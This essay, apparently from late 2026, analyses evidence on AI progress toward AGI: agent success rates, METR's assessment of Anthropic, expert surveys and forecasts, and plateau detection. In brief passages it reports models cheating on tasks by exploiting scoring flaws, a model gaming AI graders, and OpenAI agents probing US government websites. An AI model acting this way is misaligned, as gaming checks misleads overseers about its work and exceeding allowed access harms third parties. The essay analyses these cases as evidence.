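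Naam has already adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to try to account for tasks that fail because a researcher asked for something ambiguous or impossible, or because a tool broke. Such an adjustment matters a lot at an 80% threshold. If a fifth of requests were impossible, an agent that did everything else perfectly would score 80%, and any ordinary mistake would push it below the threshold.

As a rough check, the table below shows a logistic curve of the kind METR uses, fitted to OpenAI's two published success rates. The fit treats every task in a band as if its length were the band's geometric midpoint, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter band and 5.7 hours for the longer one.

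| Month | Task length at 50% success | Task length at 80% success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure at 80% matches Naam's but includes no adjustment, so the match is probably partly luck. The same calculation would give 26 minutes if 10% of the requests were impossible and 44 minutes if 20% were. But 44 minutes is still only about a twelfth of nine hours. The size of Naam's gap depends on the adjustment, but no plausible adjustment of this kind closes it.

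Naam also argues that the gap is widening. He says OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart or the original *AI 2027* scenario implied. The rough curves fit his claim at 80%, where the task length grew by only about a third in seven months. At 50% it grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. METR's 50% horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, so at 50% the horizon on real tasks is falling behind the benchmark much more slowly than at 80%.

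The 50% figures are also more trustworthy than the 80% figures, because they are close to the lengths of the tasks OpenAI reported on, while the 80% figures extend the curve to much shorter tasks. In October, OpenAI found 35% success on the longer tasks. The 80% figure would have been 24 minutes if OpenAI had found 33% success, and 9 minutes if it had found 37%. Either change would have moved the 50% figure by less than ten minutes.

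The two kinds of data may also measure task length differently. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer who is new to the problem, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates are closer to the time its own researchers would need, a task that METR would rate at nine hours might be rated at one hour by OpenAI. At most, this difference would reduce the gaps from 33-fold and 41-fold to about three-fold and four-fold.

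OpenAI has also published no success rate for people. METR bases its task lengths on the times of people who succeeded. In research, a competent person may spend four hours on a task and fail because the idea was wrong or the instructions left out an important detail. If OpenAI's researchers finished only 70% of such tasks in the expected time, 80% would be an odd standard for an agent.

Google's figures cover only one period, so they can't show a trend yet. But both companies found short horizons at high reliability, using different models and staff. Naam is right to give that more weight than a longer horizon inferred from another index.

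### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An agent can speed up research a lot without finishing whole tasks alone. METR tried to measure this effect at Anthropic, where its staff examined internal data from mid-August to late October 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency, surveys and records of computing power. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. METR published its assessment on 5 November.

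METR estimates that AI progress on well-specified tasks in October 2026 is roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The main public evidence for this is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That acceleration is hard to see in released models. Zvi notes that someone looking only at those models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept the same pace. The case for a lasting acceleration relies on internal models that outsiders can't test. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its competitors, which is easier than advancing the frontier.

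METR thinks AI now probably accounts for most of the speed-up, mainly by assisting researchers rather than working alone, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model said in informal polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and framing, and because people are bad at answering such questions accurately.

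Individuals could gain a lot from AI while their company gains much less. Suppose 55% of the time needed to develop a model is spent on work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the rest on waiting for training runs and deciding what to do next. Development would then take 45% + 55%/12, or about 50%, of the original time, so progress would be twice as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, progress would be only 2.2 times as fast unless the other 45% also sped up.

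METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. Since the finding covers only a year, it doesn't conflict with Nesov's expectation of a serious text shortage by 2028 to 2030.

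Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. METR was free to publish its conclusions, but uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reprints METR's summary in German, warns that much of the hidden evidence allowed several plausible interpretations and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgment more than it should.

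METR has some independence. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that it relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR also criticised Anthropic's public risk report from August for understating the acceleration. A forecaster should therefore treat the twofold estimate as a well-informed opinion and a good reason to doubt that progress at Anthropic is levelling off, but should have less confidence in the claim about what caused the acceleration.

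The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have a different explanation for the acceleration. Naam reports that they found faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of it, and that they leave open how much came from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Both findings can be true, because companies also spend money on staff, experiments, training environments and running their agents.

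AI's contribution is also hard to separate from the effect of higher spending. At $2,400 a day, OpenAI's median researcher would use about $600,000 worth of agents in a working year of 250 days. If those agents speed up research, forecasters could credit either the extra spending or the AI. The difference matters when budgets stop growing, because better agents would keep helping at the same level of spending, while a speed-up that came from buying more of everything each year would fade.

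### Research projects, freelance jobs and software releases

Agents have also tried complete research projects. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

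Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and people who have spent months on a question may judge a different approach to it harshly. Still, the agents completed the work that a computer can check but fell short where an expert had to decide whether the result was good. OpenAI's researchers describe the same weakness when they complain that agents lack "research taste".

Two tests of AI on paid work outside AI companies, both from autumn 2025, gave very different results. One, OpenAI's GDPval, used tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a sales forecast. Experts compared the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to matching the professionals in nearly every sector, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*.

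The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tested AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects in fields including animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. Half the projects had taken the freelancer more than about 11 hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

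The models were of roughly the same generation, so the difference came mostly from the tests. GDPval gave the model a brief, the files it needed and a clear format for the result. Models did less well in occupations that depend on working out what a client really wants. Many projects in the Remote Labor Index required video, audio or 3D design software. Agents often delivered incomplete or unusable files, or drawings of a house that changed from one view to the next, a mistake a freelancer can see by looking at the drawings.

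The 2.5% figure is a poor guide to what the best agents could earn today, because it is more than a year old and METR's time horizon has grown more than tenfold since that autumn's models. The contrast between the tests is more durable. In 2025, a forecaster would have expected AI to take over a great deal of office work within months after seeing only GDPval, but almost none after seeing only the Remote Labor Index.

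In September 2026, MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reported on a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. At that upper figure, programmers did more than twice as much coding per release (2.8 times the coding for 1.3 times the releases).

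Some of that extra code may be worthless, and some may improve existing releases in ways that a count doesn't capture. Before a release, somebody also has to review the code, test it and decide whether to publish it, and AI may not have sped up those steps as much. Downloads are an even less direct measure of what a model can do, because they depend on how much software people want. If developers released twice as many good apps, users wouldn't have twice as much time to use them. The study is therefore good evidence that more code doesn't automatically create economic value, but weak evidence of a limit on the models.

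### A missing ability or messy work

One possible explanation for these results is that agents lack an ability that real jobs require. Patel and Karpathy would say that an agent can't learn a workplace as an employee does. An OpenAI researcher knows which cluster is unreliable, why the last experiment failed and what the team lead means by "clean up the data loader". An agent has to relearn this from notes and files for each task. This limitation would explain why agents do so much better on benchmarks, where each task comes with everything they need.

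The other reading is that the models lack nothing fundamental, and that they fail because the tasks are messy, the instructions are poor, and companies haven't yet reorganised their work around agents. On this view, the same models would succeed much more often with better instructions, tools and records.

Slow adoption doesn't explain OpenAI's results well. By October, its researchers were each running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, 11 times as much as in May, and more than two-thirds ran at least four agents at once at peak times. The success rates also cover only tasks that researchers gave to agents. Adoption matters much more for Demirer, Musolff and Yang's result, and for how soon AI could transform the wider economy.

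The messiness of the tasks explains more of the failures, but they still count. Handling vague requests is a large part of many professional jobs, so an agent that needs someone else to clarify the problem first would fall short of AGI on the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, even if it then solved the problem brilliantly.

If an agent had the same chance of a fatal error in every hour, as in LeCun's formula, doubling the length of a task would square the agent's success rate. A 46% success rate on the shorter tasks would then become 21% on the longer ones. OpenAI found 35%, so failures probably cluster on certain tasks, or agents repair some of their mistakes. Clustering would fit the large differences between kinds of work, and could come from bad requests or from agents lacking an ability that only some tasks need.

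Agents' success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months within the current approach, which is harder to reconcile with a fixed missing ability. Whatever agents lack has not yet stopped them from improving at real work. Patel could reply that they are improving at everything except the last part of the job, and the slow growth of the 80% horizon somewhat supports that. But impossible requests and broken tools could also explain the slow growth, since they would limit success even on short tasks, however good the model.

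OpenAI could help separate these explanations by giving the same tasks, instructions and files to skilled programmers who had just joined the company. If the newcomers also failed half the time at first, poor instructions and missing background would explain much of the gap. If the newcomers succeeded at nearly everything a month later while the agents had not improved with experience, the critics would be right that the agents lack an ability, namely learning from experience.

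## Surveys and forecasts

Sceptics most often quote a figure from a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In its survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In November 2026, several well-known forecasters said that AI might take over AI research within about a year. Both claims could be true, although they seem to conflict.

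### The AAAI survey

AAAI (2025) prepared its report between summer 2024 and spring 2025. A panel of 24 experienced researchers covered 17 topics, and AAAI surveyed its wider community on the same topics. The survey got 475 responses, 67% from academics and 19% from people in corporate research. About a fifth of respondents were students, and just over half were in North America.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76% of those who answered a survey question on AGI thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve it. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reported this as 76% of all 475 respondents, but the number who answered the question may be much smaller, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on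 reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI, such as robots. Percentages in the ethics chapter, such as 58.75% and 71.88%, are consistent with 160 people answering.

If only 160 people answered the AGI question, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points instead of 4, which would still leave a large majority. Who chose to answer matters more than how many did. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. That is closer to Marcus's view than to the approach of the leading laboratories.

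Journalists then changed the claim. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* replaced "current AI approaches" with "large language models". The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, did the same, though the article's text refers to "existing AI systems". Gizmodo changed "unlikely" to a claim that scaling "will not be sufficient".

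Replacing "current AI approaches" with "LLMs" does little harm, since anyone who doubts that scaling every current approach would work should also doubt that scaling LLMs alone would. Calling the models a "dead end" changes the meaning more, because it drops the word "scaling". A researcher who thinks LLMs need long-term memory could answer "very unlikely" and still expect a laboratory to reach AGI by adding memory to an LLM, which would count as a success for the current approach as defined earlier.

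The answer also doesn't imply that AGI is far off. Suppose a researcher gives scaling a 20% chance of producing AGI by 2035 and, if it fails, gives some new method a 40% chance by then. She would call scaling "unlikely" to succeed, yet her overall probability of AGI by 2035 would be 52%.

The 76% is a share of respondents, not the probability that scaling will fail. If those respondents gave scaling a 5% chance of success on average and everyone else gave it 60%, the average chance of failure would be 82%. With averages of 25% and 70%, it would be 64%.

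The answers are also old. Live Science reported that some respondents saw the absence of OpenAI's rumoured GPT-5 as a sign of trouble, but OpenAI released the model that August.

### Surveys that ask for a date

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked 2,778 of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer for a 50% chance was 2047, compared with 2060 in the group's mid-2022 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, and researchers seem to have brought their dates forward in response. AI Impacts also recruited from more conferences and journals in 2023, but researchers from the old and new venues gave similar answers, so the change in recruitment doesn't explain the shift.

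The wording of the question made an even bigger difference. When AI Impacts asked about the full automation of labour instead, the median was more than 69 years later, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the researchers can't have had a settled view of when this would happen. A precise date such as 2047 therefore overstates how much they know.

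In the Forecasting Research Institute's more recent panel survey, from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions. Because these dates are conditional, the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, half of the 80%. This calculation is rough, since it combines medians from many people, but it suggests that the panel's unconditional median is later than 2050.

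Metaculus forecasters expected AGI much sooner. In late July 2026 their median forecast was August 2028 for the "weakly general" system and October 2032 for the harder set of tests, which includes assembling the model car.

### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has changed its dates several times. Its *AI Futures Model* update (December 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the project's previous model had. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before then. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported the new date for superintelligence as 2034. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (August 2026) moved the project's dates slightly earlier.

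METR's November report on Anthropic then had a much larger effect. According to Zvi, everyone who contributed to the project's new forecast now thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could take over AI research, will probably arrive in 2027. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, moved his median from about 2030 to 2027. The forecast for the AI researcher assumes that nobody deliberately slows progress by much. The group also gives a 35 to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028.

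If AI progress has doubled in speed, the three or four years that Lifland previously expected would shrink to between one and a half and two, which would move the AI researcher from 2030 to 2028 rather than 2027. This check is crude because his earlier forecast already included some acceleration, but it suggests that the 2027 date depends on progress continuing to speed up, as the project expects. Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

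Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop training on human feedback, made a similar forecast that month. He told Patel there was "a reasonable chance" that within a year developers would build AI much better than people at almost everything. Patel, quoted by Zvi in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarised this as a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down. Patel has also become more definite about his own dates, predicting in an essay quoted in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* that by 2030 AI will at least match the best human experts in every field.

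Karpathy is the best-known forecaster to have predicted a much longer wait. In an October 2025 interview, before the new coding agents impressed him, he said AGI was about a decade away. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that contributed to the original *AI 2027* timelines, cited the interview in support of its "Not-So-Fast" thesis. It had predicted that AI would take about three times as long to surpass human coders as the other *AI 2027* forecasters expected.

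| Who | When | What would have to exist | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts, researchers | October 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | A system that passes four tests, including the model car | Median October 2032 |
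| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can take over AI research | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano, as summarised by Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year, without a slowdown |

### Which kind of system will come first

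None of these questions covers both the method and the date. AAAI asked about scaling without giving a date, while the forecasts in the table don't specify what kind of system will reach AGI. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) describes a poll of researchers at a 2024 workshop and suggests that those who expected AGI to take more than two decades might doubt the current approach. But respondents were asked only when AGI would arrive, and someone could give a late date because they expect the current approach to work slowly.

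A more useful question would be whether the first system to meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition will get most of its ability from a network first trained to predict text. Forecasters could assign probabilities to "yes", "no" and "no such system by 2040". Their answers would distinguish someone who expects LLMs to reach AGI in 2035 from someone who expects a new method to reach it that year.

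The AI Futures forecast also leaves this question open, because an LLM might become good enough at AI research to discover a successor approach that leads to AGI. The AAAI respondents would then have been right that scaling was not enough, and the AI Futures Project could still have been right about 2027.

### Why the groups disagree

Different definitions explain some of the gap, but not why the AI Futures Project expects much faster progress than the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. Apart from the Institute's cost limit, AI that could outperform top experts and automate all white-collar work is at least as hard to build as the Institute's AGI. The forecasters disagree mainly about what happens once AI can do AI research. The project expects such AI to improve itself quickly until it can do everything else. A forecaster could accept a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and still expect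 AGI much later if they think experiments, computing power or slow feedback from the real world would slow this self-improvement.

The Institute's experts also answered before GPT-6 Astra, most of the autumn's mathematical results and METR's November reports, so they might give earlier dates now, as AI Impacts' respondents did after ChatGPT. But Lifland already expected AI to take over AI research in about 2030 before METR's report on Anthropic, so new evidence can account for only part of the gap.

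Each group also attracts different people. Most AAAI respondents were academics, while people who join a project about superintelligence are likely to think it could come soon. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in summer 2024, and only 3% named existential risk as their main worry about AI. Their sample may be unusual as well, because they emailed researchers who had recently published papers and used answers from only about 4% of them. They also object to asking researchers for predictions, arguing that it treats them as having special access to the future and hides how uncertain they are. The complaint about uncertainty applies mainly to reports that give only a median, since publishing the range of answers shows how much experts disagree. In a 2025 survey by the Institute, for example, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve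 a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

Access to inside information has had the greatest effect on the newest forecasts. METR had eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal research data, according to Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*. Because of Anthropic's redactions, Lifland and his colleagues had to take much of METR's assessment on trust. Christiano was also reacting to the report, so his forecast and theirs should not count as independent. Zvi finds it odd that the report surprised so many people, because staff at the labs had been saying much the same thing for months.

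Insiders don't necessarily forecast well either. Anthropic predicted that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that about a 6% chance. METR's longest time horizon was about a work week in November 2026, so Anthropic's prediction looks likely to fail. O'Donovan and colleagues suggest being sceptical of people who assess a technology in which they have a financial or political stake, and AI companies have one.

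Nobody has a record of forecasting AGI, so readers must judge forecasters on easier questions. The Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Mathematical results from autumn 2026 also suggest this. If the chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem were the same every year until 2040, a forecast of 30% overall would imply about 2% a year, and a forecast of 81% about 10%. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, and in November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge and Claude's proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. Success so soon should have surprised both groups, but it fits the higher forecast better. However, Alpöge steered the work on the Riemann hypothesis, so people may disagree about whether AI solved that problem.

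The AI Futures Project's record is mixed. It moved its dates later in December 2025, partly because it expected less acceleration from AI, but METR then reported more acceleration. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had put the chance of progress accelerating as it has at only about 4%. Individual forecasters can also be unsure of their own views. A commenter on *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) first placed their own dates between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then corrected this and admitted that their views "aren't that stable on reflection".

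Zvi warns in *AI #194* that if 2027 passes without superintelligence, people will wrongly treat everyone who took the possibility seriously as discredited. Suppose Christiano gives superintelligence a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year and a sceptic gives it 2%. If it doesn't arrive, the evidence favours the sceptic by only about 1.5 to 1, since both thought that outcome more likely than not, whereas its arrival would favour Christiano by about 17 to 1.

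## Telling a plateau from continued progress

Forecasters who expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 assume that models will keep improving at least as fast as they have. Many sceptics expect the improvement to level off. The trend lines can't yet show who is right, because growth that will soon level off looks almost the same as growth that will continue.

### Why early data cannot settle it

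The simplest model of growth towards a limit is the logistic curve:

dy/dt = r × y × (1 − y/K)

Here y is whatever is growing, such as METR's time horizon, K is its ceiling, and r is its initial growth rate. The growth rate later is r(1 − y/K), so when y reaches a tenth of K, the rate has fallen by only 10%. The table shows such a curve with an early doubling time of 3.6 months, METR's latest figure.

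| Share of the ceiling | Doubling time at that point | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3.6 months | 12 months before reaching 10% |
| 10% | 4.0 months | Start of the count |
| 25% | 4.8 months | 6 months later |
| 50% | 7.2 months | 11 months later |
| 75% | 14.4 months | 17 months later |
| 90% | 36 months | 23 months later |

In the year before the curve reaches 10% of its ceiling, the doubling time lengthens by only about 11 days. The curve then climbs from 10% to 50% in about 11 months, and a year later, growth has nearly stopped. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours were 10% of the ceiling, the horizon would level off at about 400 hours, or ten work weeks, and nobody could detect that limit from today's data.

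METR estimated the horizon's doubling time at 89 days in January 2026 and at 3.6 months in November. If both figures were exact points on one logistic curve, today's horizon would be about a fifth of the way to a ceiling of roughly 210 hours. But METR changed its tasks between the two estimates, and a change of method can easily look like an approaching limit.

The growth phase of a sigmoid contains very little information about whatever will eventually stop the growth. Stuart Armstrong explains the difficulty in *why sigmoids are so hard to predict*. While the quantity y is far below its ceiling K, the curve is practically an exponential with growth rate rM, where r is the growth rate without a ceiling and M = 1 − y/K. To find the ceiling, a forecaster has to notice M falling, perhaps from 0.98 to 0.95, in noisy data. That fall would lengthen METR's doubling time by less than four days.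 Research that Armstrong cites found that logistic curves often fit past data well but tend to forecast poorly unless the data run from before the midpoint to after it.

More data from the same phase of growth does little to locate a ceiling. *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (2025) shows that a fit to points before the midpoint can fail or give very wide ranges, and that a few points spread along the whole curve are better than many at one end. So METR would learn less about a ceiling from testing twenty more models this winter than from testing two in 2028. Fitting software also makes an S-curve flatten as early and as low as its constraints allow, according to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods. A sceptic who fits one to AI progress is therefore likely to find a ceiling not far above the latest model.

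The logistic shape is an assumption, and it is already wrong for METR's time horizon. The doubling time can only lengthen on a single logistic curve, but the time horizon's has shortened from seven months to under four. Progress may be a series of logistic curves, with reinforcement learning taking over as gains from larger pretraining runs became harder to get. Armstrong advises asking what produces the curve instead of looking for the best fit. For AI, that means looking at inputs, methods and kinds of task separately.

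### What can look like a plateau

Once scores approach a benchmark's maximum, the benchmark can't show further progress, as happened with FrontierMath's hardest set after GPT-6 Astra. It can also suggest progress that isn't there. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called its task suite "nearly saturated" just after Claude Opus 4.6 received a time horizon twice that of GPT-5.2, which had been released two months earlier. The model failed so few tasks that Lee could not tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

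Pretraining loss has a similar limit, a floor below which it cannot fall. The floor for OpenAI's sample of code is unknown, but if it were 0.65, the loss curve would have to flatten soon after reaching 0.70, no matter how much the models' abilities were still improving.

Weaker test software lowers scores, as the two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Even routine changes can shift estimates somewhat, as happened when METR (2026) moved its tests to different software for *Time Horizon 1.1* and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A chart that joins results from before and after such a change could show a bend caused by the change in testing rather than by the models.

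A chart of the best scores also doesn't show falling prices. Zvi points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that in most of the charts OpenAI published with GPT-6.2 Astra, its new models have about the same top scores as Anthropic's best but reach any given score far more cheaply. He adds that OpenAI selected the charts to look good.

Outsiders may also lack access to the best models. Zvi reports that adding recent internal models to Anthropic's version of the Epoch index raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. If companies keep their strongest systems private for longer, progress will seem to slow to outsiders even if it continues at the same pace inside the companies.

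### Slowdowns that companies choose

Training pauses can also flatten a trend, and there were several in 2026. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The Associated Press reported in late September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. Anthropic has delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026).

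If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a model that arrives six weeks late is nearly a quarter below the trend at release. METR's estimates are too noisy to reveal one delay of that size, but repeated pauses would add up. If developers trained for only nine months in every twelve, the doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to 4.8, the same slowdown as on a logistic curve at a quarter of its ceiling. Forecasters who know the dates of the pauses can exclude those weeks when they calculate the doubling time. A pause over safety shows that current models are hard to control, but it isn't evidence of a plateau because it doesn't show whether the next models would have been more capable.

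A limit agreed among developers would be harder to account for. OpenAI's Pachocki wants developers to commit to limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can understand and monitor AI better. One possible milestone for crossing them is a successor to the current monitoring of a model's written reasoning. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no sign that any other developer had agreed. A law could have the same effect. Zvi reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has listed five things AI legislation should include.

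If the companies agreed to stop at a log-perplexity of 0.70, their curves would all flatten there. But companies training on the same data would also all approach the same natural floor, so the flattening alone wouldn't prove that the limit was voluntary. Continued improvement by companies outside the agreement would be better evidence. Members would probably also reach 0.70 with less and less computing power, and go past it quickly once they lifted the limit. At a capability plateau, by contrast, a company that broke the agreement and spent ten times as much would gain almost nothing.

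Companies might also have reasons to describe disappointing results as a deliberate pause. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and only 27% of that went on serving paying users, so slower development could please shareholders, according to Világgazdaság. There is no evidence that Anthropic delayed its models because they were disappointing. But outsiders can't distinguish a delay for safety from a delay for poor results, so rivals' progress is better evidence of whether there is a plateau than a company's stated reason.

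### What can look like progress

Having test questions in the training data raises a model's score without making it more capable. If a model could answer half of a test's questions without having seen them, and has memorised the answers to a random fifth, it scores about 60%. If its successor has memorised two-fifths, it scores about 70%, even though it is no better at the subject. Evaluators can guard against this by using new or secret questions, but developers can still train on close imitations.

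Models can also pass a task without doing the work. METR removed or modified some tasks in January partly because a model could easily cheat on them, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. When the grader is an AI model, a model can also pass by pleasing the grader. Zvi found GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. If newer models have become better at pleasing graders like the agent that classified OpenAI's research tasks, part of a rise in their estimated success could be an illusion. To find out how much, people would have to check a sample of the same tasks.

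More inference compute also raises scores. This improvement is real, but it costs money every time the model runs. When a new model uses ten times as many tokens as its predecessor, the difference in their scores reflects both the better model and the larger token budget. Testing both models with the same budget shows how much of the difference comes from the model itself.

The choice of tests affects every long-running chart of AI progress. Evaluators prefer tasks that a computer can score, and Naam argues that this biases benchmarks towards clear-cut work. Reinforcement learning also works best on these tasks, so evaluators measure most carefully the abilities that developers can most easily improve. The average can therefore exaggerate general progress even if nobody cheats.

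### Observations that separate the outcomes

The rows below run from the most informative observation to the least. The first two would do most to separate the four outcomes.

| Observation | Progress continues to AGI | Capability plateau | Input limit | Uneven progress | Where it stands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from each tenfold increase in effective computing power | Steady | Falls towards zero | Steady, but increases come more slowly | Steady only on checkable tasks | Unknown to outsiders |
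| Judgment tasks compared with checkable ones | Gap narrows | Both stop improving | Both slow down | Gap widens | Judgment has improved, but there are too few tasks to compare rates |
| Length of real tasks at 80% and 99% success | Keeps growing quickly | Stops growing | Grows more slowly | Grows only for some work | Slow growth at 80%, no good data at 99% |
| Learning after release | Agents improve at a job over months | No better after six months than after a week | No clear prediction | Improvement only where feedback is quick | No public long-term test |
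| Budget above which people are better value than agents | Keeps rising | Stops rising | Rises more slowly | Rises only where results are measurable | At most $3,300 in METR's first test |
| Investment | Grows with revenue | Falls after models disappoint | Levels off before models do | Moves towards coding and similar work | Growing, but borrowing costs have jumped for some companies |
| Price of a fixed level of ability | Falls | Falls | Falls, perhaps more slowly | Falls | Falling fast |

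The gain per tenfold increase in effective computing power matters most because it separates a capability plateau from an input limit. The Epoch index has risen about 14 points a year while effective computing power grew about 11-fold a year, or about 13 points per tenfold increase. If the index rises only 9 points next year, either could be the cause. If effective computing power had grown only 4.5-fold because investors stopped increasing their spending, each tenfold increase would still have been worth about 14 points, so the cause would be an input limit. If it had grown the usual 11-fold, each tenfold increase would have been worth less than 9 points, and a plateau would be much more plausible.

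Outsiders can estimate how many chips a company has, but effective computing power also depends on how efficiently the company trains its models. A METR employee quoted by Zvi says efficiency gains appear to be a very large part of the recent acceleration. Outsiders could judge progress better if companies reported their models' losses in a common way, and much better if companies also reported the computing power used to reach those losses.

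Judgment tasks distinguish uneven progress from progress that leads to AGI. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes telling the two apart as the central question of METR's November update. It reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. Progress is hard to measure with only a few such tasks. If models went from succeeding on 6 of 20 to 10 of 20, the rise of 20 percentage points would have a standard error of about 15, so it could easily be luck. With 200 tasks the standard error would be about 5, but a person has to assess each attempt, and experts may disagree about the result.

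High reliability is even harder to measure. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks in a row, so an evaluator needs about 300 varied tasks of each length to establish 99% success with reasonable confidence. The tasks also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% are impossible, even a flawless model scores 98%, so its measured time horizon at 99% is zero. Until such a test exists, claims about 99% reliability will rest on curves fitted mostly to much lower success rates.

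METR has also tried to measure results per dollar. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only on smaller budgets. METR used a public contest in which volunteers had cut the time needed to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two. It estimated that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each further 1% gain in speed.

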